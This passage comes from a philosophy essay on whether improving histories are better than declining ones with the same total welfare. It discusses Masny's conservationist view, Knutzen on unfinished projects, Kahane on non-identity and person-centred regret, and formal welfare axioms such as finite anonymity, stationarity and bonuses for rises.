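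In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book containing Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) objects to understanding the bias as extra value that things have because they exist. Suppose that a statue is worth 10, a possible replacement is worth 12, and existing things get a bonus of 3. Before the swap, the old statue counts for 13 and the new one for 12, so we should keep the old one. After the swap, the new statue gets the bonus and counts for 15, so we should be glad of a change that we were right to oppose. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status that we should respect.

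Masny does something close to this. He states conservatism as a claim about what we have moral reason to do, and adds what he calls the Bad Acts Thesis. Temkin and Parfit had discussed the idea that deceiving people or breaking promises makes the world worse in one respect, even when nothing bad follows. Masny extends this to destroying or neglecting valuable parts of a culture. If destroying the old statue has a badness of 3, the swap leaves 12 minus 3, or 9, while keeping the old statue leaves 10. These numbers are the same before and after the swap, so Masny avoids Bader's problem.

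Some of Cohen's cases have a simpler explanation. As *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out, a consequentialist can say that a thing's historical significance is a source of its final value. An old bridge may then be worth more than a slightly more beautiful new one, and demolishing it would be an ordinary loss of value. This explanation works well for bridges and old manuscripts, but it is less clear that equality is worth more for having lasted a century.

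### Counting losses but not gains

According to Masny's conservationist view, Improvement is better than Decline only if the two differ in how well people conserved valuable parts of their culture, such as traditions, languages, works of art, shared projects and relations of equality. People in a declining society have usually let more of these go. If the people in B let a language die and equality break down, and these failures subtract 2 from B's value, then B's value is 13 and A's is still 15. The two histories tie in the mayfly world, where nobody could conserve anything, and in the case where only the food changes, because nobody there fails to conserve anything.

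B can also be better than A. This happens if A's people are careless with their culture while their lives get more pleasant by luck, and B's people look after everything while their lives get less pleasant by bad luck. Masny accepts this result, which may sound odd, but the earlier tests already gave some reason to doubt the intuition that improvement is always better.

On this view, a failure to conserve makes a history worse, but successful conservation doesn't make it better. Masny argues that if conserving things were good in itself, we would have a reason to create something valuable just so that we could conserve it later. He compares this with promises, where breaking one is bad but nobody should make one just for the sake of keeping it. Beautiful paintings still make a history better, but conserving them adds no further value.

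This asymmetry raises a problem about recovering what people have lost. Nebel thinks that we would have reason to recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, and that Cohen's conservatism doesn't explain why. He also imagines All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, becoming a Christian rock label. Cohen's principle would then protect whatever is valuable in the label and give no reason to restore the college. The same may happen to a whole culture. Suppose a conquering people suppresses a local language and its literature, and over three centuries produces a fine literature of its own. If the descendants of the conquered revive the old language and the newer literature withers, that counts as a failure of conservation, as the conquest does. This history therefore contains two failures, while the same history without the revival contains only one. The revival may still be worth it on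 balance, because conservation is only one consideration, but it seems wrong to count the recovery against this history in the same way as the conquest.

Masny suggests that something like his view may hold for lives, if people have a distinctive reason to conserve loving relationships and important projects. This would give a new explanation of Velleman's two marriages. The person who repairs the marriage keeps something valuable, while the person who divorces and remarries replaces it, even though both are equally happy in the end. The explanation works only if there was something worth keeping in the ten troubled years.

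### The Industrial Revolution and a history that stays level

Most people are glad that the Industrial Revolution happened, although it destroyed a great many ways of life. Masny points out that much of what disappeared, such as feudalism and widespread malnutrition, wasn't worth conserving. He thinks that we should regret the destruction of the natural environment, the loss of languages as states and employers standardised speech, and the erosion of women's and children's rights in the early industrial years. But he thinks that the fall in extreme poverty alone outweighs these losses. By the estimates he cites, 83.9% of the world's population lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with less than 10% now.

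Masny adds that on reflection most people have mixed feelings about the Industrial Revolution, as his view predicts. But many other views predict this too. An additive theorist who values languages and forests will regret losing them and welcome the end of poverty, without thinking that failing to conserve something is an additional evil. To tell the two views apart, we would need a case where the replacement is at least as valuable as what it replaced. A village that gives up its dialect for a language with a richer literature might be one. Someone who finds something to regret here, even after counting the dialect's own value, has a reason to accept his view.

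If improvement is not good in itself, a history that stays level should be as good as one that improves and has the same total. In the history Masny calls Plateau, the periods score 5, 5 and 5, which totals 15, like A and B. Many people will think A better than Plateau. Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) objects that conservatism gives positive cultural change no value, so "there may as well be indefinite cultural stasis".

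Masny replies by drawing on Scheffler's account of culture. Scheffler thinks that a culture survives by changing, as people reinterpret its practices, take in new influences and drop some old habits, so preventing all change would destroy it. Conserving the practice of making art therefore means letting people try new forms, not just storing old paintings. Conserving the fight against malaria means looking for better treatments. When people keep such practices alive, things usually get better. If nothing improves for many generations, that suggests they have neglected something, and Masny thinks this is why A seems better than Plateau.

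The reply works for malaria because the project has a goal that people can make progress towards. It is weaker for practices without one. Each generation of poets in a society might write as well as the last, with new forms and subjects, so that the tradition thrives without getting better. Even the fight against malaria might stall because the parasite is too hard to beat, though nobody stopped trying. In these cases Masny has to say that Plateau is as good as Improvement. Someone who still prefers Improvement is either responding to something that Masny's theory leaves out or making the sort of mistake that additive theorists attribute to people who prefer the uphill life.

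### Easter Island and bad luck

Sometimes a society declines through no fault of its own. If nobody failed to conserve anything, the decline isn't bad in the way Masny's view describes. He replies that real collapses are rarely pure bad luck, and his main example is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui. Following Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, he says that a small group of Polynesians settled the island around 800, and that their society peaked around 1200 and then declined until at least the eighteenth century. The islanders couldn't control how much timber they had, but rival groups used up much of it putting up nearly 1,000 stone statues, some weighing as much as 75 tons.

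Many archaeologists now doubt this account. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo have argued that the settlers arrived around 1200, when Diamond's chronology puts the society at its peak. They also argue that the islanders could have moved the statues upright by rocking them with ropes, which would have taken little timber, and that rats eating palm seeds did much of the damage to the forest. In a 2024 study of the genomes of fifteen islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found no sign of a severe collapse in the 1600s, which would have reduced the genetic diversity of later generations. The population seems to have grown steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took away about a third of the islanders and epidemics killed many of those who remained.

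Fifteen people is a small sample, but each genome carries traces of many ancestors. The study is about population size, so it can't show how the islanders' culture fared. The island lost its palm forest, and the islanders eventually stopped making statues, but the evidence no longer supports using Rapa Nui as an example of a people who ruined themselves through competition for status.

The conservationist view can explain why the later catastrophe was bad, since the raiders destroyed much of a living culture. But the cultural loss seems the wrong thing to emphasize here. The worst thing about the raids was what they did to the people, and someone who places no value on conserving cultures can say so. The epidemics that followed are harder for Masny to explain, because nobody intended them, and they may have destroyed as much as the raids did. He could say that the raiders were responsible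 for bringing the disease. But if a ship had carried it there by accident, the cultural loss would have been just as great, and he would have to say that the downward shape of the history did not make it worse.

He accepts this for cases of pure luck. For readers who can't accept it, he offers a weaker claim, that failures to conserve are one of the things that make Decline worse, and that many real declines involve them. This is much easier to believe, but people who adopt it still need another explanation of why decline through bad luck is worse than improvement through good luck. The pattern view is the obvious candidate.

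### Compound X

Masny applies his view to the future with an imaginary resource, Compound X, which can greatly raise living standards but will eventually run out. We could use most of it now, peak quickly and then stagnate or decline. Or we could save most of it, phase it in gradually and improve steadily until the end of our time. Masny says that if the shape of history didn't matter, either plan would be fine, other things equal. He thinks we should choose the gradual plan, and that the same goes for real things we are using up, such as fossil fuels, fertile soils and a moderate climate. In his view, we should leave our descendants enough to sustain and develop the valuable parts of their culture, which is more than they need to have lives worth living.

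The conservationist view counts against using the compound quickly. If the first generations build universities, orchestras and health services that depend on it, their descendants won't be able to keep them going. That loss would result from the early generations' choice of how much to use, not from bad luck.

But the view doesn't favour steady improvement over steady use. Suppose the choice is between living standards of 8, 5 and 2, of 2, 5 and 8, and of 5, 5 and 5. The level plan needn't involve any loss, so it ties with the improving plan unless the lack of improvement is a sign of neglect. Here living standards stay level only because people shared the compound equally. If history continues after the compound has gone, the improving plan may even be the worst, because a society that drops from 8 to 1 has more to lose than one that drops from 5. Masny avoids this by supposing that steady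 improvement lasts until the end of our time, but people planning how to use a resource don't know when that will be. For them, the conservationist view mostly recommends not building up what nobody will be able to maintain.

### Shape and loss

Masny says that his view gives no value to the pattern of value over time. To judge a complicated history, we look at the events behind the pattern and ask whether people failed to conserve things. The pattern is then useful as evidence, because a decline usually means that something went wrong. Dorsey took a similar view of the slope of value over a life.

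This changes what Masny's solution to the puzzle amounts to. On the conservationist view, when A really is better than B, the two don't contain the same goods and bads, because B also contains failures to conserve. If A and B contain the same goods and bads, including such failures, they are equally good. An additive theorist could accept all of this by counting the failures as bad and subtracting 2 from the period in which they happen. Feldman similarly counted a person's regret at a declining life as part of that life's total.

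Order still matters on Masny's view, because people can only lose what they already had. In reverse, the theft of Ada's goat becomes a gift, and a history in which people let a language die becomes one in which they create it. So we need to know what earlier periods contained to tell whether the people of one period failed to conserve anything. They failed if they let go of something worth keeping, which a society can do while its living standards are rising.

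## Can later generations complete or redeem what came before?

Masny's conservationist view is about the loss of what earlier people had. Other philosophers think later generations can improve a history by completing the work of earlier ones, or even by making up for what earlier people suffered.

### A story that stops too soon

Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, denied that we have any reason to create people just because they would be happy. He thought it wrong to create someone who would be miserable, because an actual person would then suffer, but in his view nobody misses out if a happy person never exists. So he could not object to human extinction on the grounds that it would prevent many happy lives. He still felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity's story had been exciting and some of its long endeavours were incomplete. He treated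 this as a personal preference and didn't expect his arguments to persuade anyone who lacked it.

In *Unfinished Business* (2023), Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's preference into a reason that other people could accept. He contrasts it with the more common explanation, which he calls Opportunity Cost, that extinction would be bad because of all the well-being it would prevent. On that explanation, the timing of lives doesn't matter, so a universe that lasts one generation is better than one that lasts a trillion if it contains more total well-being. But completing a project takes time and a particular order of events, since someone has to start it before anyone can finish it.

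Unlike Bennett, Knutzen thinks it plausible that we have at least a weak reason to create happy lives, so for him unfinished projects are a further reason to regret extinction. For someone who agrees with Bennett, unfinished projects may be one of the few reasons to regret it.

### Which projects count

Knutzen calls the value of completing a project, or getting closer to completing it, progress-value. To qualify, a project must already have begun and must have a goal towards which people can make progress. Science qualifies, because its goal is a systematic understanding of nature. Art probably doesn't, because nobody could say what it would mean to finish it. It may still be very valuable to keep making art, and Knutzen calls this kind of value perpetuation-value.

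The goal must also be worth reaching. Having started up a mountain does not by itself give a climber a reason to go on, and completing a worthless project has no value.

More surprisingly, Knutzen excludes moral goals such as ending hunger and injustice. We have strong reasons to make sure that any future people have enough to eat, but these are not reasons for there to be future people, and extinction would end hunger too. The goal of finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe is different, because someone has to be around to achieve it.

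Knutzen argues that the value of progress isn't just the value of well-being. He thinks it would be meaningful for future people to discover a unified theory of physical forces even if science no longer made people better off. He also compares a long future with little cultural progress and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. Suppose well-being is 5 per century in both futures. If the first lasts 1,000 centuries and the second 600, their totals are 5,000 and 3,000. Knutzen thinks there is at least some reason to choose the second future, though he allows that welfare might almost always outweigh that reason.

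Later success can also change what earlier people did. Knutzen imagines a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. When the last runner wins, the whole team wins, including the runners who have died. Likewise, an ancient astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets has a share in the theory of gravity, and Dorsey's physicist has a share in the work his student finishes after his death. Knutzen doesn't base his argument on such shares, though. He thinks it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's future achievements mainly because we contributed to them.

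Knutzen's view doesn't support the pattern view. People could finish physics while their living standards fell, as in history B, or abandon it while their lives grew more pleasant, as in history A. His view also differs from the endpoint view. Suppose that aliens gave a complete physics to a society that had never done any science. That society would know as much as one that had worked for centuries to discover the same theory, but it wouldn't have completed anything. Knutzen praises both having this knowledge and the achievement of reaching it, and the aliens could supply only the knowledge.

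### Could humanity ever finish?

Knutzen considers the objection that progress over many generations is only a pretty pattern. Suppose people spread out across a continent and passed a light from one to the next, forming a pattern that would look beautiful from space. If nobody saw it from space and nobody enjoyed taking part, the exercise would be pointless. According to the objection, there is no reason to think a pattern of discoveries spread over time is any different.

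He replies that scientists, unlike the people holding the lights, are pursuing something valuable and can find meaning in taking part. He adds that anyone who calls progress pointless unless it raises welfare is assuming that only welfare matters, which is the claim in dispute. This is fair, but his case then depends on our reaction to progress that benefits nobody, and such progress is hard to imagine. People who picture the discovery of a unified theory probably also picture delighted physicists, and that delight is part of welfare.

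It is also unclear whose project science is. For much of history, only privileged people in a few cultures could take part, sometimes at the expense of other people's projects. Knutzen answers that abandoning a project can be a loss even if it doesn't belong to everyone, and that science has very wide appeal. He accepts that valuable projects can conflict and leaves those conflicts to a theory of justice.

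Science may be impossible to finish, either because nature isn't fully comprehensible or because human minds are too limited to understand it. Knutzen answers that progress has value even if people never reach the goal. But if they can't reach it, extinction will leave the work unfinished whenever it comes, so incompleteness alone can't explain why it would be worse for humanity to end soon than in a million years. The explanation has to be how much progress extinction would prevent. If each century closed half of the remaining gap in our understanding, we would close 99.9% of today's gap in ten centuries, and extinction after that would prevent very little progress.

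If people can finish their projects, this reason to continue ends when they do. It would also never have existed if humans had never begun such projects. Knutzen admits that this would be very implausible if his were the only explanation of why extinction is bad, but he offers it as one of several. Someone who also cares about happy lives can still explain why extinction would be bad after the projects were finished.

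### Do we owe it to the dead?

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we should preserve humanity partly because of what past people sacrificed, and Ord makes similar suggestions in *The Precipice*. Perhaps we should be grateful for these sacrifices, or have a duty to make them worthwhile. Knutzen is sceptical, and says his own view doesn't depend on such duties. He thinks past injustices give us reasons to remember them and make amends, but not to keep the species going.

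It seems the living can let the dead down. If people died to establish a democracy and their grandchildren give it up out of boredom, the grandchildren have treated those deaths too lightly. But many past people never chose the projects they worked on. Nobody owes it to the slaves who built half a palace to finish it. A duty to make past sacrifices worthwhile can also require more sacrifices, as when a government continues a hopeless war so that the soldiers already killed won't have died in vain. Even a real duty of this kind might lapse when circumstances change, as Waldron thinks claims to stolen land can.

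We can care about the dead without finishing their work. Kahane, in *The Significance of the Past*, imagines that benevolent aliens offer to solve humanity's most pressing problems if people shut their history museums and destroy their archives. He thinks accepting would be shameful, because past people matter and we should respond to what happened to them. If he is right, we have a reason to know what the ancient astronomer did and to admire it. We would need a further argument to show that we owe it to her to continue her work.

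### Worth it, justified, or a reason to be glad

Finishing someone's work doesn't make up for what they suffered. Velleman thought a person can redeem a misfortune by learning from it, but Masny doubted that this works when some people suffer and others learn. Parfit asked a similar question about the whole past.

In *On what matters*, Parfit (2011) wrote that, judging by pleasure and pain alone, he was inclined to believe "the past has been worth it", because the parts he knew something about had contained more happiness than suffering. This judgement adds up happiness and suffering and compares the totals, and there are at least two ways to resist it. Some philosophers think no amount of ordinary pleasure can outweigh extreme agony. The balance may also look different if it includes the hundreds of millions of years in which animals suffered before people existed.

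Near the end of the third volume, Parfit (2017) hoped that our successors might create worlds that, "though failing to justify past suffering", would give everyone, including people who have suffered, "reasons to be glad that the Universe exists".

Parfit was right not to claim a justification for past suffering. He held that no one could ever deserve to suffer, as a review in The New York Review of Books notes, so he couldn't regard past suffering as a fitting punishment. The remaining justification is that the later benefits made the suffering worthwhile. But unlike Nozick's patient at the dentist, most people who suffered in the past died before the benefits arrived. Suppose that one generation fares at −10 and the next ten at 10 each. The total is 90, so the history is good overall on the additive view, but the first generation has received nothing in return for its suffering.

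Reasons to be glad are different, because people can be glad about things that don't benefit them. A woman dying in a labour camp may be glad that her son escaped and will live well. His life doesn't justify the camp, and she can be glad for him while wishing the camp had never existed. Similarly, someone can be glad that the Universe exists, which means preferring this history to nothing at all, and still wish much of that history had gone differently.

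It is harder to believe that everyone who suffered would have such a reason. The woman in the camp loves her son, but a child who died in agony thousands of years ago has no connection with happy people in another galaxy. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan refuses to accept a future harmony that requires the torture of one child. Parfit could reply that people can have reasons they don't recognise, including a reason to be glad of wonderful things that happen to strangers. Even so, it seems reasonable for the victims to refuse to be glad, and for the rest of us not to insist that they should be.

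A good future is a better answer to pessimism about the future than to suffering in the past. In a 2017 paper, Parfit imagined that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years but can't have children as a result, so human history ends when they die. Some pessimists would not think this bad, because they believe it is wrong to impose life's suffering on new people. Parfit thought their view had been fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. That gives us a reason to have descendants, but it doesn't help the people who lived in those earlier centuries.

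### Who pays for progress

Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) describes progress as the construction of a building over many generations. He found it strange that earlier generations seem to labour only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last will have "the good fortune to inhabit the building". Earlier generations also suffer as well as labour. *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development* explains that he thought people are drawn both to society and to conflict, and that conflict drives progress. It does so much harm that people eventually set up states governed by law, and after many wars those states form a federation to keep the peace, too late for the people who died in the wars.

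The Russian writer Alexander Herzen objected more angrily in *From the Other Shore*, which he wrote around the time of the failed revolutions of 1848. One of his characters asks whether we want to condemn living people to be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". (Caryatids are columns carved as women.) The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who liked to quote this line, presented Herzen as an opponent of anyone who would sacrifice the present to a distant ideal. The blog Six Foot Turkey (2025) questions this reading, because the line belongs to a character and other passages in the book suggest the opposite, but the objection deserves an answer whether or not Herzen held it.

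Berlin also points out that the distant goal may never arrive, while the present suffering is certain. This is a good practical reason for caution, but the complaint about fairness doesn't depend on it. Even if the dance were certain to happen, the caryatids could complain that they were holding up the floor and would never dance.

Their complaint applies to history A, where people in the first period have a welfare level of 2 and people in the third have 8. If the rise was pure luck, the history is unequal, but nobody suffered for anyone else's gains. If the first generation's hardship produced the third generation's comfort, the worst-off also suffered for the benefit of the best-off. The narrative view favours histories in which early hardship leads to later success, so it rates A highest in the version that is least fair to the first generation. A history that stays at 5 in all three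 periods avoids this unfairness.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls considered Kant's and Herzen's complaints natural but misplaced. Later people can't send benefits back to earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that people who never live at the same time cannot cooperate with each other. Rawls concluded that the direction of the benefits is neither just nor unjust, because nobody can change it. But a society can be unjust in how much it requires one generation to save for the next. Rawls proposed limiting this to what people would agree to if they didn't know which generation they belonged to.

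This is a good reply to a complaint about time itself, but Herzen's character was asking what we wish to do to people. A government that takes grain from starving peasants to pay for steelworks isn't dealing with an unalterable fact, and the peasants' complaint against it is just. Parents who live frugally so that their children can study may have no complaint. A rising history can therefore be unfair in one respect, and how unfair it is depends largely on whether the early generations chose their sacrifices.

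### Different events, different people

Kahane argues in *History and Persons* that wishing history had been kinder to the people in it is more complicated than it seems. A war or plague soon changes who is born, which raises the non-identity problem that also arose for reparations. Kahane thinks he would almost certainly not have existed without the Holocaust, and that almost nobody alive today would exist if the Roman emperor Constantine hadn't converted to Christianity.

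Many people are glad to exist and also wish that the Holocaust had never happened. We can imagine a history in which they exist and the Holocaust doesn't happen, but Kahane thinks regret should concern realistic alternatives. It would be absurd to regret that the Allies didn't kidnap Hitler and replace him with Charlie Chaplin. He concludes that we should wish the atrocity away, even though this means wishing ourselves away. We can still be glad that we were born, given that the atrocity happened. But accepting the horrors because they led to us would mean treating history as if it had been heading towards our births.

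Wishing for the best history that was realistically possible probably means wishing for one without the people who suffered in ours. Preventing the Black Death would have meant that different people were born afterwards in place of almost everyone who was, including the victims of the First World War. Earlier improvements would change even more, and the best possible history might not contain any humans. Kahane says that removing evils by removing their victims is "like using a guillotine to stop a headache". Following the philosopher Robert Adams, he thinks we regret past tragedies mainly for the sake of the people who suffered in them, and a history without those people isn't better for them.

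He therefore distinguishes two ways of judging the past. From an impersonal perspective, the better history is the one that contains more value, whoever lives in it. From a person-centred perspective, what matters is how things could have gone better for the people who actually existed. The invented numbers below show how far the two can differ. The people born later are different people in each row.

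| Course of history | People alive at the turning point | People born later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history, with a war | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| No war | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| A longer war, then a golden age | 1 | 12 | 13 |

From an impersonal perspective, the longer war is best. Kahane's own example is a Second World War in which Germany does better on the Eastern Front and millions more people die, but the Soviet Union collapses and a more peaceful and prosperous era follows. On this perspective, we should wish this had happened, although it would have been worse for most people who lived through the war. We should also prefer a history with a vast number of people whose lives were barely worth living to one with fewer people who lived well, if the first had more total well-being. This would give us an odd reason to care about past people's use of contraception.

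The simplest person-centred view adds up the well-being of the people who actually existed, which gives 9 for actual history, 7 for the history without a war and 1 for the longer war. On this view we should be glad of the war, because so many people owe their existence to it. Kahane rejects this conclusion too. He gives much more weight to sparing the worst off than to preserving later lives that depended on their suffering, so he ranks the history without a war first. He admits that this is only a sketch of a theory, and that any plausible version will sometimes require us to wish, for the sake of others, that some people had never existed.

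The person-centred perspective also limits how much better history could have been. Preventing the Black Death would have helped people alive in 1346 and some born soon afterwards, and preventing the First World War would have helped people alive in 1914. We can't combine these improvements, because without the Black Death the people of 1914 would never have been born. From this perspective, no realistic history is better for everyone who has ever lived.

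But caring only about actual people would be a mistake, because it would allow us to prefer a history that was slightly better for them even if it also contained many other people who suffered terribly. Kahane thinks we have some reason not to wish miserable people into existence, but needn't wish for happy ones. He still gives priority to actual people, so he may sometimes have to prefer that merely possible people had suffered instead of actual ones, which he finds unpleasant but not clearly wrong.

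Kahane's argument has an odd consequence for histories A and B. Masny could suppose that both contain the same people at different times, but two real histories that diverged in their first period would soon contain different people. Suppose that A happened. Its first generation fared at 2 and would have fared at 8 in B, while its later generations wouldn't have existed in B. If we give most weight to the worst off, we should wish that B had happened. Suppose instead that B happened. Its first generation would have fared worse in A, and its unhappy last generation wouldn't have existed, so A would have been better for nobody who ever lived. So someone who prefers A to B in a realistic case can't prefer it for the sake of the people in B.

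## What follows if the order of good and bad times counts?

Suppose history A (2, 5, 8) is better than history B (8, 5, 2), though not for the sake of anyone who lives in either. Then order itself must add value to A or take value away from B. To write this as a formula, a defender of the pattern view must say how much order is worth, and we can then apply the answer to other histories. Let u1, u2 and so on up to uT be how well things go in each of T periods, and suppose these numbers include everything that makes a period good or bad. On the additive view, the value of a history is just their sum.

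### Finite anonymity

Welfare economists use the name finite anonymity for the rule that a history keeps the same value when a finite number of its periods change places. Under this rule, A and B are equally good. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026), in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*, write it as W(xπ) = W(x), where x is the list of welfare levels, W gives the value of a list, and π is any reordering that leaves everything after some date where it was. According to *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020), the economist Peter Diamond made this rule an axiom in 1965 to express the equal treatment of all generations.

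Swapping the first and third periods of A gives B, so anyone who ranks A above B on these numbers must reject finite anonymity. Masny can keep it. On his conservationist view, B's numbers are incomplete because they don't subtract the failures to conserve.

People who discount the future also reject finite anonymity, but they favour B. If each period counts for 10% less than the one before, A scores 2 + 4.5 + 6.48 = 12.98 and B scores 8 + 4.5 + 1.62 = 14.12. Discounters favour early generations, whereas pattern theorists will say that they favour no generation and care only whether things are getting better.

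The axiom does cause trouble for histories that never end. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) cites a proof by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra that, given enough possible welfare levels, no way of assigning a number to every endless history can satisfy both finite anonymity and Strong Pareto, the rule that a history gets better whenever some generations gain and none lose. Dubey and colleagues avoid this by weakening Strong Pareto so that a gain has to count only if it goes to a generation that was clearly worse off than all but finitely many others. Their measure gives the same value even when infinitely many periods change places. This is hard to accept, because a history that alternates good and bad centuries then ties with one in which only one century in a million is bad. None of this supports ranking A above B, though, because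 the plain sum satisfies both rules for histories that end.

### A bonus for each rise

The simplest way to reward improvement is to add some multiple a of each rise and subtract the same multiple of each fall. With a = 1, A scores 15 + 6 = 21 and B scores 15 − 6 = 9. But when we write out the bonus for a longer history, nearly all of it cancels:

a(u2 − u1) + a(u3 − u2) + … + a(uT − uT−1) = a(uT − u1).

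The bonus depends only on the first and last periods. A history that goes 2, 5, 5, 8 and one that goes 2, 8, 2, 8 both sum to 20 and earn a bonus of 6, so both score 26. The people in the second history lost everything they had gained and had to start again, but this doesn't change the score.

The obvious repair is to count falls double. The steady history still scores 26, since it never falls, while the other scores 20 + 6 − 12 + 6 = 20. This fits the common thought that losing something is worse than never having had it. In general, if rises count a times and falls count b times, the value of a history is

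sum + a(uT − u1) − (b − a)F,

where F is the total of all its falls. So the repaired version still rewards a low start and a high finish, and adds a charge for ground lost along the way.

The size of that penalty depends on where one period ends and the next begins. If four periods score 2, 8, 2 and 8, averaging them in pairs gives 5 and 5, with no fall. A century of famine between two centuries of plenty might count as a catastrophe or hardly at all, depending on whether periods last a hundred years or a thousand. Beckstead admits that there is no "privileged" way of carving up history, but he was after rough totals, and moving the boundaries hardly changes a plain sum. A pattern theorist who wants to penalize falls has to say which ones are real and which result only from how history was divided.

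### Making the first generation worse off

We can also rearrange the simple version, in which rises and falls count equally, as a weighted sum:

(1 − a)u1 + u2 + … + uT−1 + (1 + a)uT.

With a = 0.5, the first generation's welfare counts for half and the last generation's counts one and a half times. The two generations get different weights purely because of when they live, so it is hard to claim that the pattern theorist favours nobody. With a = 1, the first generation's welfare counts for nothing, and with a above 1, it counts against the history.

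Suppose welfare is 5 in each of two periods, and a = 1.5. The history scores 10, with no bonus because welfare doesn't rise. If the first generation's welfare is cut to 1, the sum drops to 6, but the rise of 4 earns a bonus of 6, so the history scores 12. Making the first generation worse off has made the history better, even though nobody gained anything.

Philosophers call this kind of result levelling down. The name comes from the debate about equality, where critics object that if equality were good in itself, blinding the sighted would make things better in one respect. Masny raises the same objection to the pattern view. He finds it highly counterintuitive that improvement over time has any value when people can achieve it purely by harming early generations.

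A pattern theorist can avoid the worst of this by keeping both a and b at 1 or less, so that harming a generation never makes a history better overall. But doubling the falls, as in the repair above, exceeds that limit. With a = 1 and b = 2, a history of 8 and 5 scores 13 − 6 = 7, and cutting the first generation from 8 to 5 raises the score to 10. If falls count triple, even a golden age that harms nobody makes a history worse. The history 5, 8, 5 scores 18 + 3 − 9 = 12, while 5, 5, 5 scores 15.

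Even when a and b are small, the levelled-down history is better in one respect. Some egalitarians accept the parallel claim about equality, and a pattern theorist could accept this one. The objection then doesn't refute the view, but it does limit how much order can be worth.

Masny argues that his own view avoids this problem because how well people look after their culture isn't a function of well-being, so nobody can conserve more of it simply by making someone worse off. That seems right about bridges and languages, but it is less clear about equality, which he also lists as worth conserving. If some people in an equal society start to become better off than the rest, one way to keep the society equal is to make them worse off. Masny can answer that the equality worth conserving lies in how people treat one another. But in his Found Equality case, people become more equal because new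 resources help the worst off, so equality there seems to depend on how well off people are.

Masny's view allows one history to be better than another even though it is worse for everyone. He imagines Decline+, which contains the same people as Improvement at different times, each of them better off. Suppose Decline+ goes 9, 6, 3, so that the people who would have had 8 at the end of A have 9 at the start of Decline+. If failures to conserve subtract 4 from its sum of 18, Decline+ scores 14 and A, at 15, is better. Masny accepts this and says that anyone who values something besides well-being must sometimes accept such a trade. He also suggests that the badness of failing to conserve a thing is proportional to its value, so a slight loss of culture would not outweigh a large gain in welfare.

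This is a fair reply, but the pattern view does worse on the same case. With a = 1, A scores 21 and Decline+ scores 18 − 6 = 12, even though nobody in Decline+ may have neglected anything.

### Does the past change what we should do next?

Suppose rises count once and falls count triple, and people are choosing between two plans for the next two periods. One plan gives 5 and 5, and the other gives 3 and 7. Which plan is better depends on how well things went in the period that just ended.

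| Last period | Plan 5, 5 | Plan 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 + 1 + 4 = 15 |
| 8 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 15 + 4 = −1 |

After a period at 2, both plans are improvements, and the steeper one ranks higher. After a period at 8, both begin with a fall, and the one with the shallower fall ranks higher. This reversal happens only when falls count more than twice as much as rises. When they count exactly double, the plans tie after a period at 8, and when they count the same as rises, 3 and 7 is always ahead by 2. Economists call the requirement that rules out such reversals stationarity. As Dubey and colleagues define it for endless histories, removing a first period that two histories share must leave their ranking unchanged.

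Parfit raised a well-known objection of this kind to the view that we should maximise average well-being over all of history. On that view, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, so research in Egyptology could be relevant to the decision. In Beckstead's more elaborate version, world leaders commission a study and decide that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth building. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by a vast civilisation, now out of reach, whose members had wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the system matters much less because the universe has already contained so much value. Beckstead thinks this would be unreasonable. He defends Period Independence, the principle that, by and large, how much a period adds to history doesn't depend on what happens in other periods. He says explicitly that this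 rules out giving weight to the "shape" of history across periods, as Velleman gives weight to the shape of a life.

The formula is less vulnerable to this objection than the average view, because everything before the last period, including the Egyptians' lives, adds the same amount to both plans. Only the last period can affect the choice. The Egyptians would matter on a version of the formula that gave credit for surpassing the best period so far.

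Even dependence on the last period is strange. Suppose archivists discover that officials falsified the records and that the previous generation, now all dead, fared at 8, not 2. The discovery affects nobody alive, and each plan would give people the same lives as before. If falls count triple, the planners should now switch from 3 and 7 to 5 and 5. It is hard to believe that they have a reason to. The conservationist view also makes present reasons depend on the past, but less oddly, because the languages and institutions that people have reason to conserve still exist and can be found without an archive.

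Beckstead doesn't claim that Period Independence captures everything people care about. He suggests that if order matters, avoiding extinction becomes more important, because the best of human achievement probably lies ahead. This reasoning applies to a choice between a long future and none, but not to a choice between two long futures of different shapes.

### The area under the curve

Ord's model treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve, which assumes that order doesn't matter. The curve's height at a moment can be the average well-being of the people alive then, but not the average over everyone who will ever live, because then one century's contribution would depend on the others. Ord also does not discount value just for coming later, and he points out that on his assumptions a future a thousand times as long is a thousand times as good, other things being equal.

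The model yields a result that looks surprisingly like the bonus. Suppose people could advance all progress by a small amount of time δt, so that humanity reaches every later point on its curve that much sooner. If the date on which humanity ends stays fixed, Ord shows that the gain is approximately

(vτ − v0) δt,

where v0 is the height of the curve now and vτ its height at the end. If humanity now stands at 2 and will finish at 8, a year's advance is worth 6, the same as the bonus for climbing from 2 to 8 with a = 1. The shape of the curve in between drops out here too.

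But Ord's gain of 6 comes from a larger total, not from the rise itself. Humanity skips a year at level 2 and gets an extra year at level 8 before the end. If the end also comes a year earlier, perhaps because a dangerous technology arrives sooner, the extra year disappears and the advance lowers the total by 2. Some of the attraction of progress may therefore come from expecting more time at a high level, which an additive theorist can welcome without caring about order.

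### A long enough future outweighs the path

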